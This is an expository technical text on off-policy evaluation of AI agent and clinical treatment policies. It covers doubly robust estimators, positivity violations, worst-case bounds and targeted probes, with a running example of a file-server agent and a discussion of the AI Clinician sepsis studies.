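Kang and Schafer tested what happens when neither model is exactly right. They simulated a population in which a quantity has a mean of 210 and half its values are missing. Estimating the mean from the people who responded is a problem like off-policy evaluation, with "responded" as the logged action. The analyst sees only distorted versions of the four variables that determine the outcome and whether a person responds. The wrong models still look trustworthy. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the corresponding correct model.

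The table gives the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated samples.

| Method | Samples of 200 | Samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone, wrong | 3.26 | 1.72 |
| Weighting alone, wrong | 8.35 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust, both right | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| Doubly robust, only the probabilities right | 3.28 | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model right | 2.48 | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 12.96 | 157.21 |

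The doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be right, as the theory predicts. When both are wrong, it does far worse than the outcome model alone, and more data makes it worse. A few enormous weights cause much of the error, but its median error is also larger than the outcome model's (5.32 against 1.15 in the samples of 1,000).

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied in *Comment* that the example happened to suit the outcome model. When they reran the simulation with the missing and observed values exchanged, every doubly robust estimator that Kang and Schafer had considered beat the outcome model. They agreed about the weights, however. In one of their simulated samples, a person who did respond had an estimated response probability below 1 in 17,000. When weights vary that much, they wrote, no single estimator is adequate, and the analyst should either not estimate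 the mean or show how much the estimate changes under different models.

When the logging policy rarely takes the actions of interest, an accurate outcome model is more valuable than accurate action probabilities. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated studies of a treatment whose true effect is 1. In the hardest setting, 10% of 500 patients received the treatment, and they differed greatly from the untreated patients. The doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 0.89 when only the outcome model was correct and 4.06 when only the treatment probabilities were correct. Using the wrong outcome model by itself gave an error of 1.13.

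That is a problem for developers of AI agents, who are more likely to have the right probabilities than the right outcome model. Yang, Thomas and Li recommend restricting the question to cases where both treatments were reasonably likely, for example by dropping cases where either had a probability below 5%. This rule would discard the entire server log, because every file had a 2% chance of being overwritten.

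### Sequences of decisions

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sequences by applying the one-step formula backwards from the last decision. Let Q̂(s,a) be the model's prediction of all the harm from this step to the end if the agent takes action a now and follows the target policy afterwards. Let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s,a) over the target policy's actions. Leaving out the discounting of later outcomes, the estimate from step t onwards is

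Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ × (cₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ))

with D equal to zero after the last step. The analyst computes D₁ for each logged sequence and averages the results. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the same estimator without the recursion, which also removes the need to know the length of the sequences in advance:

D₁ = Σₜ [ Wₜcₜ − WₜQ̂(sₜ,aₜ) + Wₜ₋₁V̂(sₜ) ]

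Here Wₜ is the product of the weights up to step t, and W₀ is 1. The terms Wₜcₜ add up to the per-decision importance-sampling estimate. The other terms average to zero over many logs and reduce the variance if the model is good.

Jiang and Li show that a model reduces only the variance that comes from the logging policy's choice of actions. Even with a perfect model, randomness in the outcomes remains, and the weights still multiply. Suppose the server company handles files in batches of three and its model predicts 2 losses per 1,000 overwrites. In one batch, the old policy overwrites all three files and nothing goes wrong. The estimator works backwards from the last file, giving estimates of −0.049, −1.3 and finally −32.5 destroyed files. About one in thirteen logs of 10,000 batches contains such a batch. It lowers the log's average estimate by 0.003 destroyed files per batch, while the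 true average is 0.0015.

Thomas and Brunskill also propose a self-normalized version. With a single logged sequence, it estimates the performance of the logging policy, and the estimate moves towards the target policy's performance as the log grows. If the logging policy is safer than the target policy, as on the server, this bias makes the estimator understate the risk.

### A model against a clean log

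Kang and Schafer quote the usual argument for these estimators, that they give the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences". With a log that contains no catastrophes, the server company's doubly robust estimate is 0, even though the company knows the old policy's probabilities exactly. This is because a model fitted to that log predicts a risk of 0 for every action, which makes the direct estimate and every residual 0.

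Now suppose the company has knowledge from outside the log. It has overwritten 1,000 files on a copy of the servers and destroyed the only copy of a file twice, so it sets the model's prediction for overwriting to 0.002. This is twice the true risk, but much better than zero. The direct estimate is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. Each of the 200 overwrites in the log then has a residual of −0.002 and a weight of 25, so the correction is

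200 × 25 × (−0.002) / 10,000 = −0.001

and the doubly robust estimate is 0 again.

If the log had contained one destroyed file, the estimate would have been 0.0025, the same as from importance sampling. The outside knowledge makes no difference in either case. Rearranging the formula shows why:

doubly robust estimate = importance-sampling estimate + (direct estimate − weighted average of the model's predictions in the log)

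Both terms in the brackets estimate the harm that the model predicts under the target policy, so they cancel except for chance variation in the number of overwrites. With 190 overwrites in a clean log, the estimate would be 0.00005, and with 210 it would be −0.00005, even though a probability can't be negative.

This cancellation protects the analyst from a bad model, but it also removes a good model's prediction. It also gives the clean log far more weight than it deserves. If overwriting did fail 2 times in 1,000, a run of 200 overwrites would still contain no failures 67% of the time. Even a perfect model would not help much, because almost all of the error comes from the randomness of outcomes. Setting the prediction to the true risk of 0.001 reduces the variance by 0.1%.

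In one respect, the company is worse off than with importance sampling alone. Importance sampling gives a standard error of exactly zero on a clean log, which should make an analyst suspicious. With the model included, the standard error is 0.00007, and the usual 95% interval reaches up to 0.00014. The true risk is more than three times that upper limit, even though the result looks respectable. Jiang and Li also describe a strict interval that holds for any sample size, and remark that such intervals are usually too pessimistic for practical use. For the server log, the strict interval's upper limit is about 0.34, nearly 700 times the true risk.

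### Knowing the probabilities exactly

A defender of the method could reply that AI developers have an advantage over most statisticians. Hospitals don't record how likely a doctor was to choose a treatment, but software that picks actions at random can record the probability of each one. Dudík and colleagues call this "perfect logging", though they add that engineering constraints often prevent it in complex systems. Wan and colleagues assume the probabilities are known, because the learner often collects the data. If the probabilities are right, the doubly robust estimator is unbiased even if the outcome model is wrong, provided the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy may take.

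The reply is correct, but as with importance sampling, an unbiased estimator is right on average over many logs, and the information in that average comes from the logs that contain a catastrophe. A company whose log contains no catastrophe lacks that information.

Unbiasedness makes the problem unavoidable. An unbiased estimator must be right on average whatever the true risk is, including when overwriting is harmless. In that case every log is clean and the true risk is zero, so the estimates from clean logs must average zero. If the estimator never returns a negative probability, each of those estimates must be exactly zero. The estimates depend only on the log, so a clean log also gets an estimate of zero when overwriting is dangerous.

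Robins and colleagues describe a similar conflict. They state that when the probabilities are known, every exactly unbiased estimator has the doubly robust form for some choice of outcome model, and that any of these estimators can give estimates outside the range of the observed outcomes. They conclude that when weights vary a great deal, keeping the estimate within its possible range matters more than unbiasedness.

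### Estimators that keep the outside knowledge

Any estimator that preserves the company's outside knowledge must be biased. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016) proved a related result in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*. If situations rarely repeat and the analyst cannot assume that outcomes follow a learnable pattern, no estimator can beat importance sampling or the doubly robust estimator by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so doing better requires some trust in a model.

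Their switch estimator uses the model's predictions for actions whose weights exceed a threshold and weighting for the rest. For the clean server log, a threshold below 25 gives an estimate of 0.001, and a higher one gives 0. According to *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, 2019), the automatic rule for setting the threshold allows for model errors of up to 1. Using the model for overwrites could then bias the estimate by as much as 0.5, so the rule keeps the weights and the estimate is 0.

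Su and colleagues shrink the weights in the correction instead. One version caps them at a value λ, and another replaces w with λw/(w² + λ), which reduces the largest weights most. When λ is zero, both versions give the direct method, and as λ grows they approach the full doubly robust estimator. With a weight of ŵ on each overwrite, the clean server log gives

0.001 × (1 − ŵ/25)

A cap of 10 therefore gives 0.0006, close to the true risk of 0.0005. But another cap could give anything between 0 and 0.001, so the company needs a way to choose the cap.

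The tuning rule sets the amount of shrinkage to minimize the estimated variance plus the square of a bound on the bias. In tests under 108 conditions built from nine datasets, it usually beat the alternatives. It fails on the clean server log because it counts the gap between the model and the log as bias in the model. It selects a cap of about 24.9, which gives an estimate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the true risk. A cap of 4.2 again minimizes the true squared error and would give 0.0008, but finding it requires already knowing the risk.

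Targeted estimators use the weights to adjust the outcome model. The analyst shifts the model's predictions until the weighted residuals sum to zero, then averages the shifted predictions, so the estimate always stays in the possible range. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits the general method to van der Laan and Rubin in 2006. In *Estimating Effects on Rare Outcomes*, Balzer and van der Laan (2013) adapted it to rare events by using outside knowledge to limit how likely the outcome can be. In simulations, their version did at least as well as matching, weighting and the standard targeted estimator, and it remained doubly robust.

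A limit on the risk of overwriting would still apply if the log contained no catastrophes, but the estimate of that risk would fall to the lower limit. If the company were sure that overwriting fails at least once in 2,000 times, the estimate for the target policy would be 0.00025. With a lower limit of zero, it would be 0. An upper limit prevents excessively high estimates after a catastrophe, but it does not raise the estimate when there has been none.

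Bayesian estimators combine outside knowledge with the log, weighting each by how much evidence it contains. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) starts with a prior for the outcome of each action, updates it on the log, and uses the posterior means in the direct method. It does not add a weighted correction that would cancel the prior.

For the server company, the simplest version pools the test on the copied servers with the log. Two failures in 1,200 overwrites give a risk of 0.0017 per overwrite and 0.00083 for the target policy. The 200 clean overwrites lower the estimate by a sixth instead of erasing it. The result depends on how much the outside knowledge is worth:

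| Source of the figure of 2 in 1,000 | Estimate for the target policy after the clean log |
|---|---|
| An expert's guess, worth 100 overwrites | 0.00033 |
| The company's test of 1,000 overwrites | 0.00083 |
| A supplier's record of 10,000 overwrites | 0.00098 |

We cannot tell from the log which of these to use. For instance, if the supplier's files nearly always had a second copy, its record would understate the danger, and we would not discover the mistake from 200 clean overwrites.

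The 2024 method also links actions through shared hidden factors, so that evidence about one action changes the estimate for similar ones. This helps when there are thousands of possible actions and little data on each, but the estimate for a rare action depends heavily on the assumed similarity. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds that choosing the policy with the best Bayesian estimate works better than choosing cautiously. However, it measures success by average performance over problems drawn from the prior, and a company that must avoid even one catastrophe has reason to care about cases where its prior is wrong.

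## The positivity assumption

The target policy in the server example only archives and overwrites files, and the log contains both actions. Suppose the company considers a policy that archives 50% of files, overwrites 49% and purges 1%. The log contains no purges, so neither importance sampling nor an outcome model fitted to the log has any data on them. Both methods assume positivity, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy may take. Many papers call this assumption overlap, support or coverage.

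The standard estimators still return a number when the assumption fails. Plain importance sampling adds nothing for the 1% of decisions in which the new policy purges, which amounts to assuming that purging is harmless. The self-normalized version in effect assumes that purging is as risky as the policy's other decisions on average. A doubly robust estimator uses the outcome model's prediction for purging, with no residuals to correct it. The effective sample size even rises slightly, from 784 to 799. The weights now average 0.99 instead of 1, but nobody would notice the shortfall because chance variation in the number of overwrites typically moves that average by about 0.03.

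### One decision and whole histories

For a single decision, positivity is the condition that, for every situation s that can arise and every action a,

if π(a|s) > 0, then μ(a|s) > 0

The condition must hold in each situation separately. A log of thousands of temporary-file purges does not satisfy it for a policy that also purges customer records.

Medical researchers often use a stronger version. In *Positivity* (2022), Zivich, Cole and Westreich require every action to have some chance of being taken in every relevant group of patients, because they want to compare treating everyone with treating no one. The weaker condition is enough to judge a single policy. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* states it for treatments over time. After any history possible both in the data and under the target policy, every treatment the policy may give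 next must also be possible in the data.

Histories matter because a log can contain every action and still lack a dangerous combination. Suppose a safeguard made the old agent archive the next file after each overwrite. The log would contain many overwrites but never two in a row. A policy that overwrites half of all files at random would overwrite both files in a quarter of consecutive pairs, which destroys data if the second file is the backup of the first.

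In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) check for such gaps when they evaluate rules for discharging patients from intensive care. For each 12-hour period, they count the patients whose care so far has followed the rule and calculate the percentage for whom the doctors' next decision also followed it. They look at the count as well as the percentage because high agreement means little if few patients are left. They also calculate both figures separately for patients the rule would keep and those it would discharge. Otherwise a very cautious rule could seem well covered even though the doctors had discharged every patient before the rule would have.

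*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 neither mentioned positivity nor reported checking whether it was violated.

### Structural gaps and chance gaps

In 2010, Westreich and Cole distinguished two ways for an action to be missing from data. In a structural violation, some people could not have received the treatment. In a chance violation, they could have received it, but none of those in the sample did. More data will usually fix a chance violation eventually, at least when there are few kinds of patient, but will never fix a structural one.

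The data alone do not show which kind of gap it is. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, 15 of 246 people share a certain combination of characteristics, and all 15 received the treatment. Such people may always receive it, but if each had a 1% chance of going without, all 15 would still receive it 86% of the time.

A statistical model can hide the gap by using data from similar people. Zivich and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a common machine-learning method that groups people together. If the software is set to put at least ten people in each group, the forest gives usable treatment probabilities for the 15 people. With a minimum of five, it can estimate their chance of going without treatment as zero, and the calculation then requires dividing by zero.

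An operator who can read the agent's rule can tell whether a gap is structural, because the rule gives the probability of each action. The server agent purges with probability exactly zero, so its gap is structural. If the probability were 1 in 100,000, a log of 10,000 decisions would still have a 90% chance of containing no purge, but a log of a million decisions would almost certainly contain at least one.

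Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, also count it as a violation when a group rarely receives a treatment. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* reports that in New Zealand, only 2–3% of people who do not attend religious services start attending monthly in any given year. Nothing prevents the others from starting, but the study concludes that its data cannot show what would happen if they all did, and that a large sample does not solve this problem.

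### Text that a language model almost never writes

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text, including a command to purge a file, also has a probability above zero. In theory, a language model's log therefore satisfies positivity for any target policy.

In practice, the old model's probability of taking an action can be positive but too small for importance sampling to work. Suppose the old model purges a file once in a billion decisions and the new one does so in 1% of decisions. The importance weight of a purge is then 10 million. If each log holds 10,000 decisions, only about one log in 100,000 would contain a purge. With any other log, importance sampling would estimate the risk from purging as zero. If a log did contain a purge that destroyed a file, the estimated risk would be at least 1,000, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

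Doctors give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it only by mistake, so the probability is not quite zero. Zivich and colleagues still call this a structural violation of positivity, and their formal definition requires each probability to be above some fixed minimum. By that standard, a language model's log covers only the texts that the model writes reasonably often.

Many operators also stop the model from choosing very unlikely tokens, or make it always choose the most likely one. Most texts then have a probability of exactly zero, so positivity fails in theory too.

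### Two worlds with the same log

Logs tend to lack data on the actions whose danger an operator most needs to measure, because careful policies avoid those actions. If engineers suspect that purging is dangerous, they build an agent that does not purge, so its log contains no evidence about purging. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, note that a logging policy could cover every action by choosing uniformly at random, but that this may be ethically or financially prohibitive when some actions are undesirable.

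Safe actions can also be missing from the logs. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, simulated an office agent that chooses among eleven tools. In some runs the logging policy never used three of them, including two that check for approval before changing a record. A policy that always used such tools caused no unsafe outcomes when Li ran it, but it was impossible to establish from those logs how well it would do. Li stresses that permission to use a tool does not guarantee positivity, since an agent may be allowed to use a tool it has never tried.

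No method can get around a structural gap using the log alone. To prove this, imagine two worlds that are identical except that purging is always harmless in one and always destroys the file in the other. In either world, the probability of a particular log is the product, over its decisions, of

d(sᵢ) × μ(aᵢ|sᵢ) × P(cᵢ|sᵢ,aᵢ)

where the last factor is the probability of the recorded outcome. The two worlds differ only in this last factor, and only when the action is a purge. But μ is zero for purging, so a log that contains a purge has probability zero in both worlds. Every other log has the same probability in both.

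An estimation method uses only the log, so it gives any particular answer with the same probability in both worlds. A policy that always purges has a risk of 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so any estimate of its risk is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. For the policy that purges 1% of files, the corresponding error is at least 0.005. These bounds apply to any algorithm and to a log of any size, even a billion decisions.

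The same reasoning applies to safety tests and Bayesian methods. If purging passes a test based on the log 95% of the time when it is harmless, it also passes 95% of the time when it is fatal. And because the log is equally likely in both cases, updating on it should not change an assessor's odds between them.

A model that fits the log perfectly may still be wrong about the missing action. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives an example in which each patient starts at 0 or 1, and treatment adds 1. Nobody in the data receives treatment. A formula that predicts the starting value for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones fits these data exactly, but is wrong for every treated patient, whose true value is 1 or 2.

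The proof concerns only what the company can learn from the log. The company could still read the manual for the purge command or try the command on a copy of the servers.

### Gaps that positivity does not cover

A log can fail to reveal a danger even when positivity holds. Such failures have different remedies, though people often describe them all as a lack of coverage.

| Missing from the log | Server example | Does positivity hold? | Effect of more logging under the same policy |
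|---|---|---|---|
| The action | No purges | No | None |
| The rare outcome of a logged action | 200 overwrites, no file destroyed | Yes | Would eventually show the danger, by destroying a file |
| The situations of deployment | Overwrites logged on servers with nightly backups, before a move to servers without them | Yes, on the old servers | None |

Positivity requires only that the logging policy might take the action. The 200 clean overwrites satisfy it, although the log contains none of the outcomes the company is worried about. An analyst who concludes that the log is adequate because positivity holds will miss the danger of overwriting.

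Positivity is also a condition on two policies in the same range of situations, so it offers no protection when the situations change. Li tested an outcome model under new conditions where approval information was out of date twice as often and services had faults more than twice as often. The model's average error rose from 0.018 to 0.095, on a scale where completing a task is worth 1. A doubly robust estimate had an error of only 0.023, but it used a new log from the changed conditions. Li notes that the old log alone would not have been enough without further assumptions.

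### Worst-case bounds

When an action is missing from the log, an analyst can report a range. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 that if every outcome lies between 0 and 1, filling in the unobserved outcomes with 0 gives a lower bound, and filling them in with 1 gives an upper bound. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) restates the result for a medical treatment, where the width of the range is the share of people who did not receive the treatment. Khan and colleagues apply the idea to policies by estimating the part of a policy that the log covers and bounding the rest.

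For the policy that purges 1% of files, the covered part of the risk is 0.49 × 0.001 = 0.00049. Purging adds between 0 and 0.01, so the total risk is between 0.00049 and 0.01049. Over 10,000 decisions, that means between 5 and 105 destroyed files on average. The range would stay 0.01 wide even with a longer log. In practice it would be wider, because the company does not know the risk of overwriting either. Using the earlier upper bound of 0.015 per overwrite raises the policy's upper limit to about 0.017.

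Over a sequence of decisions, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. The policy has a 63% chance of purging at least once in 100 decisions, so the chance of a catastrophe over those decisions could be anywhere from about 5% to 65%. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) gives a version of Manski's bounds for sequences, which uses the best and worst possible outcomes wherever the recorded actions differ from the actions being evaluated.

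According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. When the outcome is a catastrophe, such bounds effectively ban purging files. If the company accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe over 10,000 decisions, each decision may carry a risk of about one in a million. The upper bound can meet that limit only if the policy purges fewer than one file in a million.

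Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that if outcomes can only move in one direction as treatment increases, the bounds become informative even for a treatment nobody received. If the company is sure that purging is at least as dangerous as overwriting, the lower limit on the risk of purging rises from 0 to 0.001, but the upper limit stays at 1. To lower the upper limit, the company would have to assume that purging is no more dangerous than some action in the log, which is what it wanted to find out.

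Khan and colleagues instead assume that an action's average outcome changes only gradually between similar situations. If the old policy had purged some old files safely, this assumption would limit how risky purging slightly newer ones could be. Khan and colleagues suggest varying the assumed rate of change to see how much the conclusion depends on it. The action must appear somewhere in the log, so the approach cannot help with the server agent's purges. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) makes a similar assumption about changes in the treatment itself, such as its dose, and warns that it may be hard to justify over the full range. Gradual change is also doubtful for catastrophes that have a threshold. For example, destroying copies of a file does no permanent harm until the last one is destroyed.

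The company may be able to compare two policies even if it cannot estimate the risk of either. Li proves that the company can identify the difference in their risks from the log if, in each situation, both policies take each unlogged action equally often, because the unknown risk then cancels. For instance, if both policies purge the same 1% of files, the difference depends only on how they treat the other 99%.

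Li used this result to design a fallback rule. The agent follows a new policy unless the new and existing policies choose different actions and the log does not cover both. In that case, it follows the existing policy. In five test runs with gaps in the log, the comparison with the existing policy had no unavoidable uncertainty under this rule, while for an unrestricted new policy the range was 0.13 wide on average. However, ordinary sampling error remained, and Li could not certify an improvement in any of the 15 runs on public data. Falling back on the existing policy also preserves any risks that policy has.

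### Taking the action on purpose

The company could fill the gap by making the agent purge files at random. If the agent purges 0.1% of files over 10,000 decisions, the log should contain about ten purges. If half of all purges are fatal, these will destroy five files on average.

Stopping at the first loss would limit the damage to one file, but the chance of losing that file is 99.3%. If only one purge in a thousand destroyed a file, ten purges would probably all be harmless, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 0.3 on the risk of each. Finding the danger would take many more purges, because random trials reveal it by causing a catastrophe. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the company must make enough attempts to expect about three, whatever the risk per attempt.

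*Proactive Service Agents* recommends randomizing an agent's decisions only when there is real doubt about which option is better, an ethics committee has approved the trial, and safeguards are in place. An action that may be catastrophic will rarely meet these conditions. Randomization is more useful for actions whose effects the company can reverse, such as overwriting files that it has just backed up.

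### Keeping to logged actions

The company could also choose a policy that never purges, so that the log covers everything the agent may do. Petersen and colleagues describe all such responses as giving up part of the original question to get one that the data can answer. *DOLCE* (2025) makes the same point about methods that change the target policy to fit the log. The company then learns about a policy that may not be the one it wanted.

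Some of these methods never violate positivity, because they only change how likely the old policy's existing actions are. In one version, the analyst multiplies the odds of an action by a fixed number, so an action with zero odds stays at zero. But satisfying positivity this way provides little safety. The old server policy overwrites files at odds of 1 to 49, and multiplying these odds by 49 gives the target policy, which overwrites half of all files. The target policy's true risk is 25 times the old policy's, and the clean log does not show this increase.

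Restricting the agent to logged actions can also make it less useful. In Li's simulation, an agent trained on a log that included all the tools scored 0.51. An agent trained the same way on a log missing three tools scored 0.36, while hand-written rules that could use those three tools scored 0.50.

Pessimistic offline learning builds this restriction into the choice of policy by judging each policy on a cautious estimate of its performance. Wan and colleagues assign the worst possible outcome wherever a policy would take an action that the logging policy never took, which steers the learner towards policies that the log covers. They point out that assigning the best possible outcome instead would make the learner seek out untested actions. An earlier method gave a policy a value of minus infinity if it took an unlogged action in any recorded situation, so it could not choose sensibly when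 every available policy did this somewhere. Wan and colleagues' method can still choose sensibly in that case, and its guarantee of near-optimal performance requires only the best policy to satisfy positivity.

Pessimism protects against purging but not against overwriting. Suppose the company counts a destroyed file as a loss of 500 GB, while overwriting frees 10 GB and archiving frees 2 GB. After 200 overwrites without a loss, the upper bound on the risk of overwriting is 0.015, so the cautious estimate of its net benefit is 10 − 0.015 × 500 = 2.5 GB. Since this is more than the 2 GB from archiving, a pessimistic learner would overwrite every file and destroy about ten over the next 10,000 decisions.

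Requiring stronger evidence before acting did not help in Li's experiment. Li let some agents act only if the log contained at least five examples of the same action in the same kind of situation, and penalized actions on which the fitted models disagreed. With these restrictions, the agent trained with doubly robust estimates acted on 43% of tasks instead of 74%, and its score fell from 0.50 to 0.34. The share of tasks with an unsafe outcome did not fall (0.88% with the restrictions, 0.81% without). Li notes that disagreement between the models did not reliably reveal out-of-date approvals.

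### Targeted probes

An auditor who may run a few new trials, or probes, can choose them to fill the gaps in the log. Li, Bi and Ding propose a method for this called CAD (Flow-Constrained Audit Design). For each combination of situation and action, the auditor squares the target policy's frequency of reaching it and divides by its frequency in the combined data from the log and the probes. The sum of these terms is large when the data contain few examples of something the target policy does often. CAD chooses the probes that minimize this sum.

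The auditor cannot place the agent directly in a chosen situation, because each probe has to start where the agent normally starts and reach the situation through its own actions. The method therefore estimates how actions lead from one situation to the next. In the experiments, the auditor ran the probes in three rounds and updated these estimates after each.

The first test was a small grid in which the target policy's true value was 3.0. The table shows the mean squared error with a log of 100 runs.

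| Data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Log alone | 8.81 |
| Log and 5 random probes | 8.49 |
| Log and 5 runs of the target policy | 0.74 |
| Log and 5 CAD probes | 0.09 |

With 200 probes, running the target policy did almost as well as CAD (0.006 against 0.004). In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 logged runs and 50 probes, the error was 28 for CAD, 75 for runs of the target policy and 121 for the log alone. Li, Bi and Ding also tested a driving policy in a simulator built on recorded traffic. With 1,000 logged drives and 50 probes, CAD's typical error was less than half that of running the target policy. In one driving test with a smaller log, though, running the target policy gave the more accurate estimate.

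These results concern average performance, and a crash in a simulator does no harm. Li, Bi and Ding leave the design of probes for the worst outcomes to future work. The method currently ignores how harmful an action might be. If the server company had 100 probes for the policy that purges 1% of files, the formula would assign 94 to overwriting and 6 to purging. If half of all purges are fatal, those six would destroy three files on average.

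The company can run these probes on a copy of its servers without asking anyone, if the copy behaves like the original. On live servers, the customers whose files might disappear have a stronger claim than the auditor to decide whether to run them. Li suggests that operators may need a human approval step before they give an agent more autonomy. But approval does not make a lost file recoverable, and for harms that reach far beyond the company and its customers, perhaps nobody has the authority to approve the test.

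## Evidence from clinical treatment policies

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they should not try a new way of treating patients without some evidence that it may be better than current practice. They use hospital records as a log. The patient's recorded condition is the situation, the treatment is the action, and the doctors are the logging policy. The target policy is a treatment rule. It may be as simple as adding a second drug once the dose of the first passes a threshold, or a program may have learned it from the records.

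Doctors do not record how likely they were to choose each treatment, so researchers estimate these probabilities from the patients' recorded condition. This works only if there is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the records include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The usual worry is severity of illness, because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively and sicker patients die more often. A treatment that saves lives can therefore look deadly in records that omit how ill patients were.

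Suppose a technician, rather than an agent, had made the server company's old decisions. Before overwriting a file, the technician checked a backup list that flags nine out of ten sole copies, and left the flagged files alone. The log does not mention this list. It would show about one destroyed file per 10,000 overwrites, while a new policy that ignores the list would destroy one per 1,000. A longer log would only make the company more confident in the wrong rate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that statistics alone cannot verify that the records include every confounder, so people who know the field have to judge.

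### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best dose of each remains uncertain. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program splits the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states according to the patient's condition, and suggests a dose of each treatment. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the program's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. That figure came entirely from patient records, since nobody had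 yet treated a patient on the program's advice.

Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician in 2019. In their own version of the system, importance sampling usually rated giving no drugs above the doctors' policy, and they argued that the same flaw affected the original estimate. They also objected that four-hour blocks are too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition. Sun and Tang (2025) found some support for this second objection in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours, and policies learned with one- or two-hour blocks had the best estimated results overall, although the pattern varied with the training method.

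Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They agreed that the high score for giving no drugs was misleading. Importance sampling can evaluate that policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. But they argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends higher doses of vasopressors than doctors give on average.

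That is a fair answer to the specific charge, but it does not identify the patients the AI Clinician's estimate depends on, those whose doctors happened to act as the program would have. These patients may be unusual in some other way, and there may be very few of them. The reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the program's recommendation. Stays lasted about 14 blocks on average. Even if each block had an independent 50% chance of matching, only about one 14-block stay in 16,000 would have matched throughout.

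The reply also describes a simulation of 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, in which 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the real data. This shows that the model can reproduce the results of the treatments doctors gave, but not that it can predict the results of other treatments. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that their system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment and that it needed prospective testing on new patients.

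### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

The 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues, which shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper, shows in detail how such estimates go wrong. It used records of 19,275 sepsis patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not. The researchers learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855, repeating this with 50 random splits.

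The learned policy always picked the same action in a given state, so its importance weight is zero for any patient whose doctors departed from it even once.

| Group | Patients | Average stay in four-hour intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |
| Treated throughout with the doctors' most common action for each state | 167 | 6 |
| Treated throughout as the learned policy recommends | 25 | 3.7 |

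The estimate for the learned policy thus depended on 25 patients, who typically stayed for 15 hours instead of 52. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, though the usual formula would give a smaller number unless all 25 had equal weights. About 21% of all the patients died. An ordinary sample of 25 equally weighted patients would therefore include about five deaths, and the estimated death rate would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction. But these 25 were skewed toward short stays, because a longer stay gives doctors more chances to disagree with the policy.

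The estimators gave conflicting results. Plain importance sampling and the plain doubly robust estimator were wrong by many orders of magnitude. An outcome model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, on a scale where the doctors scored 30 and a score of 50 would already mean that nobody died. The self-normalized doubly robust estimator favored the learned policy, but it uses the same optimistic model. With self-normalized importance sampling, which uses no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and a policy of never treating anyone scored highest.

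The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The data contained no records of equally sick patients who went untreated, and so no evidence against leaving them untreated. The algorithm therefore rated that option above treatments with known poor results.

Some errors came from how the researchers had set up the problem. When the only decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, the algorithm did so far more often than doctors, since it had no other way to help patients who needed more care. This overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options. The policies also depended on how patients' conditions were summarized. The researchers grouped patients into 100 clusters, and when they repeated the clustering from different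 random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

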